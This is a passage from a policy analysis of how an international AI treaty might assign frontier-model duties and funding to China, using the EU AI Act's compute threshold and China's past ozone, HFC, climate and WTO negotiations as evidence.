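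Governments that want strict rules would object that the minimum duties were too weak. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine how AI might be governed by a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general duties and adds detailed ones in later agreements called protocols. They point out that the general duties usually set a minimum, which ambitious governments can exceed but others may treat as all they have to do.

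The floor would therefore have to include any duty whose neglect could harm other countries, such as securing a dangerous model's weights. Governments could safely leave matters like public education about AI to national pledges. But a floor that high would leave China much less of the freedom that made the Paris Agreement acceptable to it.

### Thresholds for models

A treaty could also base its duties on the model, regardless of the country it comes from. The European Union's AI Act already does this within the EU market. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

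These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including Chinese ones, and the Act gives no extra time or lighter terms to companies from developing countries. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

The Act is a limited model for a treaty because a Chinese company can avoid its duties by staying out of the EU market, and because it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. To cover models that companies never sell, a treaty would have to impose duties on training.

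Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose worldwide rules based on the risk of each system:

| Risk to global safety | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international laboratory may build and run the system |
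| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until adequate safeguards exist |

China would have to license its leading developers and bar them from work in the two highest risk categories. It could probably accept licensing, since it already requires companies to register many AI services. Both China and the United States would find it much harder to hand their most advanced work to an international laboratory.

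Countries without frontier developers would have very few obligations but would still want a say in the rules. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that a handful of large economies cannot decide the governance of AI alone. The treaty could meet this objection by giving every party a vote, including those with no models to declare.

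Developers could try to stay just below a compute threshold, and some would do so without trying. Researchers often estimate the compute that a language model needs for its initial training with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold. V3 was still competitive with leading American models of the time, and DeepSeek built its well-known reasoning model R1 on it.

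A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, developers could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations with only 10<sup>24</sup> a little over two years later.

Distillation can save still more compute. A model can also perform better by using more compute while answering, which a limit on training compute does not count. This is a particular problem for China, because its developers have had strong reasons to save training compute since the American chip controls began.

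A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, many companies will use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train fairly ordinary models. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models.

Compute works best as an early warning, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts but can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists. A treaty could require a declaration above a certain amount of compute and base stricter duties on test results. The European Commission can already place a model in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities, even if the model falls below the EU's compute threshold.

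Someone would also have to update the threshold. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the head of a new international agency could immediately impose a 30-day change if waiting posed a security risk. A majority of a 15-member council would then have to approve the change. China would have a permanent seat on the council but no veto, so it could be outvoted on how much compute its own companies may use. That might trouble Beijing more than the original threshold.

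### Equal frontier duties, different payments

The last design would use thresholds like these to assign frontier duties, and separate rules for funding. Every country with a frontier developer would have the same testing, security and reporting duties. Its income and the size of its economy would determine how much it paid into a common fund and whether it could receive help.

China would pay about a fifth of the budget under the UN scale. It would probably object more to paying than to the frontier duties, since in climate talks it has refused any duty to fund other countries. The draft treaty bases its agency's regular budget on the UN scale but relies on voluntary contributions to help members build capacity. China might accept the same division, because it pays UN dues on that scale without giving up its developing-country status.

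Cai and Guan suggest that a fund could pay for at least one computing centre in each region, with 10,000 or more advanced chips. They want the money to come from the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and "capable Southern countries". The least developed countries would get cheaper access. Within three years, each of these countries would have at least three to five certified technical staff for its regulators.

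The two scholars do not list the capable Southern countries. China may not be among them, because the scholars' definition of the Global South excludes it for the purposes of AI. A treaty would have to make such a large contributor's position clear.

Aid of this kind could also create a new frontier developer. If the chips were H100s, 10,000 of them working on one training run at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach the EU threshold in about a month. Equal frontier duties would cover that run even if the data centre was in Kenya. The host might need help to carry out the duties, but it would not be exempt.

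Donors could abuse the system too. A Chinese or American company might sell cloud services to a ministry at the usual price while the company's government counted the sale as aid. The fund could prevent this by counting only cash and services that it had valued independently.

Another danger is that governments may ratify some protocols to a framework convention and ignore others, as Villalobos and Maas note. China could join a protocol on sharing AI's benefits but stay out of the one on safety, while the United States might do the opposite. Villalobos and Maas propose making some benefits conditional on compliance, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does.

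### Where published proposals leave China

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no category for developing countries. Every party must ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and report those above 10<sup>22</sup> before they start. The only countries with special status are China and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council, which get permanent seats on the treaty agency's council.

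Joining would normally let China buy AI chips that American controls now deny it, with the agency supervising the sales. Non-members would normally get no chips. For chipmaking equipment, however, the agency would consider the risk that a buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. The United States could use that rule to argue against selling China the most advanced machines.

Equal limits would also keep American companies ahead. The ban on new training does not itself require countries to delete existing models, and developers could train those a little further, but Chinese companies could not catch up by training larger ones. The draft gives no country access to another's models without the owner's permission. Supporters of the draft might reply that a small lead hardly matters if the alternative is human extinction, but Beijing would find this convincing only if it shared that fear.

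The draft also allows members to use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against a country developing superintelligence. China has treated much milder measures as threats to its sovereignty, so it would probably object to this provision whatever concessions it received on developing-country status.

The proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would do more for countries with little capacity. Its agency would provide licensing and safety audits directly in countries without their own accredited body. The researchers say the benefits and risks of AI should be shared fairly, and suggest separate protocols on access and on distributing the gains. But they do not give a formula for contributions or say which countries would receive money. China could be a donor, a recipient or both under the proposal.

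Villalobos and Maas warn that the world could end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety but avoid rules that threaten their lead. China might lead a group of developing countries that want both strict measures against AI's risks and strong duties to share its benefits. A single convention could bring the two groups together, but Villalobos and Maas do not work out how it would classify China or divide the costs.

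This route could be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement took effect 22 years after it, but the Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention by only a few months. To avoid a long wait, Villalobos and Maas want the first treaty to include specific duties where governments already agree, and perhaps deadlines for negotiating the remaining protocols.

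Some groups now want to apply common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) explicitly to AI. In December 2025 the G77 regretted that the outcome of a UN review of digital policy did not mention the principle. The bloc complained that the omission ignored "structural disparities in capacities and resources among countries", according to Global Digital Justice Forum's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026). The forum held a session in Geneva in July 2026 on how to put the principle into practice.

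Third World Network reported that the forum and an allied group, the GSA, have also proposed CBDR between developed and developing countries as a basis for cooperation on AI. They use it to ask for support for locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South. Their request is for money and access, and meeting it would not require anyone to delay safety tests in Beijing or Hangzhou. The two groups also object to corporate impunity, which would be hard to reconcile with exempting a large technology company from its duties because its home country is developing.

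But dividing countries into developed and developing does not settle which group China belongs to. If China counted as developing, it could claim help from a fund that many poorer countries had more right to use. If it counted as developed, other developing countries might fear for their own status, as they did in Nairobi.

### Sample clauses

A treaty could let China keep the label "developing country" but give the label no effect on frontier AI duties. The illustrative clauses below do not come from any existing draft. In them, a "covered model" is one that exceeds the treaty's compute threshold or shows a listed dangerous capability in tests.

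> **Illustrative clause on frontier duties.** The duties to declare, test and secure covered models and to report serious incidents apply equally and from the same date to every Party under whose jurisdiction a developer trains or holds such a model. No Party may cite its level of development to delay or reduce these duties.

> **Illustrative clause on status.** A Party may describe itself as a developing country. Neither that description nor any duty under this Agreement affects the Party's status or rights under another agreement.

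> **Illustrative clause on assistance.** The Fund shall help Parties that need support to carry out this Agreement. A Party may not receive money from the Fund if it pays 2 per cent or more of the regular budget or if its income per person is above the world average.

The second clause follows the approach China took at the WTO in 2025, when it kept its developing-country status but gave up new benefits. The clause would also protect China's position in climate and ozone talks. Under the third clause, India and Kenya could receive money. China and the United States could not, because of their contributions, and the UAE could not, because of its income.

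American negotiators might object to even calling China a developing country, since Congress has asked for China's reclassification under several treaties. They could point to the first clause as evidence that the name brought no advantage on frontier AI. Beijing might dislike the last sentence of that clause, because other governments could cite it as a precedent. Negotiators could drop the sentence and rely on the words "equally, and from the same date", but they would then have to make sure that no other article let a country claim extra time.

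## What moved China in earlier negotiations

Whether Beijing would accept clauses like these depends on what it hopes to gain from an agreement and what it fears losing. Five earlier decisions offer some evidence. China joined the ozone treaty in 1991, reached understandings with the United States on HFCs in 2013 and on climate targets in 2014, resisted reclassification in 2023, and gave up new WTO benefits in 2025.

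### The 2013 understanding on HFCs

From 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed every year that the parties to the Montreal Protocol phase down HFCs. More than 110 countries supported the idea, but China, India and Brazil blocked it. Chinese delegates said that HFCs were a climate problem, so governments should deal with them under the climate convention. That would have suited China, which had no binding emissions target there.

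*China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart 2013) found that the main obstacles were inside China. State-owned chemical companies had built HFC plants that they could not convert to make substitutes, and they sent representatives to the treaty's meetings to object. One of them, Sinochem Lantian, increased its profits from HFCs and similar chemicals by 48 per cent between 2010 and 2011.

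A split within the government made these companies harder to overrule. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, could regulate HFC emissions, but the weaker environment ministry led China's delegation. NDRC officials did not want China to take on climate duties in talks that another ministry ran.

By 2013 the market was changing. The European Union had banned a common HFC from air conditioning in new car models in 2011. *Growing Apart* (Yang 2023), which draws on interviews with negotiators and companies, found that most big Chinese producers were already working with foreign companies on substitutes. Chinese air conditioner manufacturers, who accounted for a third of world exports, had gone further. Between 2011 and 2013 they and other makers of cooling equipment got $53.5 million from the Multilateral Fund and spent most of it converting production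 lines to propane, which does far less harm to the climate.

The EU also stopped accepting the carbon credits that Chinese factories earned by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. China therefore had less to gain from keeping HFCs in the climate talks. In early 2013 the NDRC warned chemical companies that it would not tolerate a continued refusal to discuss cuts.

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, to phase down HFCs using "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol", according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down*. Countries would still report their HFC emissions under the climate convention, which Hart says was the only way to win over the NDRC. The agreement's text gave no dates or amounts.

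On 6 September the two presidents agreed to set up a group within the Montreal Protocol to discuss an amendment. The White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* shows that the group would also consider "financial and technology support to Article 5 developing countries". China had therefore put support for developing countries, including itself, on the agenda before it negotiated any cuts.

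The June announcement surprised Chinese industry. "We knew it was coming, but we did not know it came so soon," a Chinese scientist told Yang. In Kigali in 2016, the government again went further than its companies wanted, agreeing to a freeze starting in 2024 although the main industries preferred a later date.

China also broke with India. The two countries had coordinated their positions for years, and China had supported about half of India's statements in the HFC talks. At the first annual meeting after Sunnylands, it supported none, and an interviewee told Yang that India felt "betrayed". The Kigali Amendment let developing countries choose between two timetables. Most chose China's, and nine followed India's later one.

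China's timetable was still fairly lenient. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, points out that the cap leaves room for China's HFC emissions to grow. China did not accept the amendment until June 2021, according to ChemLinked, a site on chemical regulation. But the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies reports that China froze production capacity for five common HFCs that December, two years before it had to.

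American diplomacy alone cannot explain China's decision, because Washington also approached India in 2013 and got only a promise to consider the idea. Yang attributes the difference partly to trade. Chinese manufacturers needed to sell in countries that were turning against HFCs, while India's industry sold mostly at home. China's political system also let its leaders overrule the companies that remained opposed, but this cannot explain the timing, because China had the same system in 2012, when it was still blocking the proposal.

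### Six possible causes

The table rates six possible factors in each decision. "Strong" means that China would probably have acted differently without that factor, and "some" means that it probably made the decision easier. The ratings are judgements. For 2023, they refer to China's reasons for refusing.

| | 1991: ozone treaty | 2013: HFCs | 2014: climate targets | 2023: reclassification | 2025: WTO |
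|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and technology | Strong | Some | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Threatened loss of trade | Some | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Prior bargain with Washington | Weak | Strong on timing | Strong on form | None | Unclear |
| Domestic interest | Some; ministries disagreed | Strong; industries disagreed | Strong on content | Strong | Some |
| Reputation among developing countries | Some | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |
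| Freedom to keep the status | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| What is disputed | Whether the fund or the trade ban mattered more | Whether diplomacy or changing markets mattered more | Whether China would have done the same anyway | Which reason was decisive | How much China gave up, and why it acted then |

When China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, money seems to have mattered more than trade. The 1987 treaty already banned trade with countries outside it, but China stayed out until it had won the Multilateral Fund. Zhao and Ortolano also credit China's wish to look cooperative and keep a leading voice in the developing world. Work by Tang Xiaoyan, a Peking University professor who began studying ozone loss in 1984, also helped persuade the government to send observers to the early talks.

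Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, compares China's decision to join with India's. India's small manufacturers, scientists and environment ministry had little interest in joining, but India ratified anyway to get the money and avoid the trade ban. Those two incentives might therefore have been enough for China without its other motives. Pfluger doubts the approach would work where governments cannot combine clear payments with a credible economic threat.

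Whether the United States influenced China's 2014 climate pledge is disputed. *China’s Climate Emissions Pledge Is What they Would Have Done Anyway* argues that the pledge was identical to an energy strategy that China announced a week later to fight local pollution. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) also linked cleaner energy to Xi's campaign against smog. Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, said the government had used several studies to choose 2030 as the peak year for emissions. He called China's targets "attainable with sufficient effort", according to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015).

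These accounts explain China's promises better than they explain why Xi made them beside an American president. Legal Planet (2014), an environmental law blog, suggested that Chinese leaders wanted outside support for economic reform at home. The joint announcement also gave China influence over the UN agreement. When talks in Lima nearly failed a month later, Xie and the American negotiator Todd Stern rescued them by copying the phrase about "different national circumstances" into the UN text, according to Climate Home News' *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal*.

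China kept its developing-country status throughout. Xie had told the Americans that China should not have to follow the same rules as rich countries, according to Fox Business' *US, China differ on global plan to cut carbon emissions*.

The causes are hardest to separate in 2023, because reclassification threatened China's deadlines, grants and position in climate talks all at once, and the United States offered nothing in return. Almost all the evidence on the 2025 decision comes from official statements and outside analysts. It is unclear whether that decision was part of China's trade bargaining with Washington.

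### A pattern and its exceptions

In these cases, China generally accepted heavier duties when it kept its developing-country status and made the decision itself, and resisted when another government tried to take that status away. In Kigali, it even chose the stricter of two timetables for developing countries.

But China may simply accept duties when it has little to lose. Its 2014 pledge was close to its own energy plans, its HFC cap left room for growth, and it gave up new WTO benefits when members were agreeing on very little. Under the 2023 proposal, it would have lost time and money as well as its developing-country label.

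China's delay in accepting controls on the pesticide methyl bromide supports this explanation, because ratifying the controls would have brought China more aid without affecting its developing-country status.

China has also accepted heavier obligations that it did not choose. Other governments demanded strict terms when China joined the WTO in 2001, and its UN dues have risen with its income because a formula links the two.

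China's response to the illegal CFC-11 emissions is a more complicated exception. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the Environmental Investigation Agency accused 18 Chinese companies of involvement. At a meeting in July 2018, China's delegate dismissed these as "baseless accusations". Between August and October, China inspected 1,172 companies and found two illegal production sites. In November it admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". China yielded to outside pressure, but only by enforcing a duty it had already accepted, and independent scientists had evidence that was hard to dismiss.

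Arms control is an exception in the other direction, because China refused to negotiate even though nobody was threatening its developing-country status. It rejected three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia in 2020 because its arsenal was smaller than theirs.

Five cases are few, and two of them are closely related. Xie was central to both the 2013 and the 2014 agreements. He had earlier been the minister in charge of China's ozone programme, which Hart considers an important reason for the HFC breakthrough. Obama was also president both times, so the two agreements may show what a few people could achieve more than how China usually behaves. A government has asked the parties to a treaty to reclassify China by name only once, in 2023, so nobody knows how China would respond to a better offer.

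### What is different about AI

China's manufacturers could replace HFCs with propane and keep selling air conditioners. A company that agrees not to train a more powerful model has no similar substitute to sell. This makes China less likely to accept limits on AI than limits on refrigerants. The lack of a substitute matters much less for testing and incident reporting, which let companies keep developing their models.

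Military rivalry also makes limits and inspections harder to accept for AI than for refrigerators, which mattered little to either country's security, because both armed forces want better AI. The same rivalry could make China more willing to exchange warnings, because each government has reason to fear mistaking an accident for an attack.

AI develops much faster than any of these negotiations moved. Seven years passed between the first HFC proposals and the Kigali Amendment, and almost five more before China accepted it. AI's speed favours small arrangements that two governments can start without ratifying a treaty. It may also lead China to delay accepting limits if it expects to catch up soon.

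In 2013 and 2014 the United States wanted an agreement and was willing to make promises of its own. President Donald Trump now opposes global regulation of AI. His opposition reduces the pressure on China, which has little reason to restrict its laboratories while American ones remain unrestricted. It also lets Beijing improve its reputation by calling for global rules while giving up little.

China could accept stricter duties to protect its reputation among developing countries, if those countries asked for them. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore could have real influence over efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. These countries could host the data centres that train powerful models, and developing countries have helped shape international rules before. But so far, most developing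 countries have asked for access to AI more than for stricter testing.

China also has little need for foreign money to regulate its AI companies, so other governments cannot use a fund to persuade it, as they did in 1991. China could give up any claim to aid and lose almost nothing, which would remove one American objection to its status. Advanced chips might take the place of money in a bargain, but unlike the money for replacing CFCs, they could help China build weapons.

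### Four possible outcomes

China and the United States could agree on a few identical duties without a treaty or any mention of development status. They have already agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and could add testing before release. Such an agreement would become more likely if an AI accident harmed people in both countries, or if each government made its own companies report incidents. A published definition of a serious incident or a Chinese rule on reporting would be an early sign of progress. If the agreement's text again mentioned "different national circumstances", China might be reserving the right to do less.

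China could instead announce its own frontier commitments, as it has with climate. This would be more likely if its regulators already planned the rules, or if it wanted to draw a contrast with a reluctant United States. The two governments might compare plans in private first. In February 2014, nine months before announcing their climate targets, they agreed to share information about their plans for after 2020 (China's Foreign Ministry, 2014). A serious pledge would cover every model above a stated threshold, not just a percentage of models, and let outsiders check the results.

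A larger bargain would exchange American chips for Chinese limits or inspections. It would require three conditions:

- Chinese developers still need American chips when the talks take place;
- Washington accepts the same limits for its own companies;
- inspectors can check compliance without exposing military secrets.

Each government would also have to believe that the other's promises would last. Putting export controls on the agenda of the AI dialogue would be an important sign, as would a trial inspection of one data centre in each country. Beijing could also show interest by letting more US-approved chips into mainland China.

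Finally, an argument over status could wreck the talks. This would be more likely if the Senate again demanded China's reclassification, as it did in 2022, or if China asked for extra time before testing its models. If the World Bank classes China as a high-income country in July 2027, American critics will have a new argument against China's developing-country label, and China might defend it more firmly. Other developing countries might then support China, as they did in Nairobi.

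Warning signs would include an American draft that listed China as developed, or a Chinese draft that applied common but differentiated responsibilities to frontier AI. If WAICO also began writing rules for frontier models, the world could end up with two sets of rules and no agreement covering both American and Chinese laboratories.
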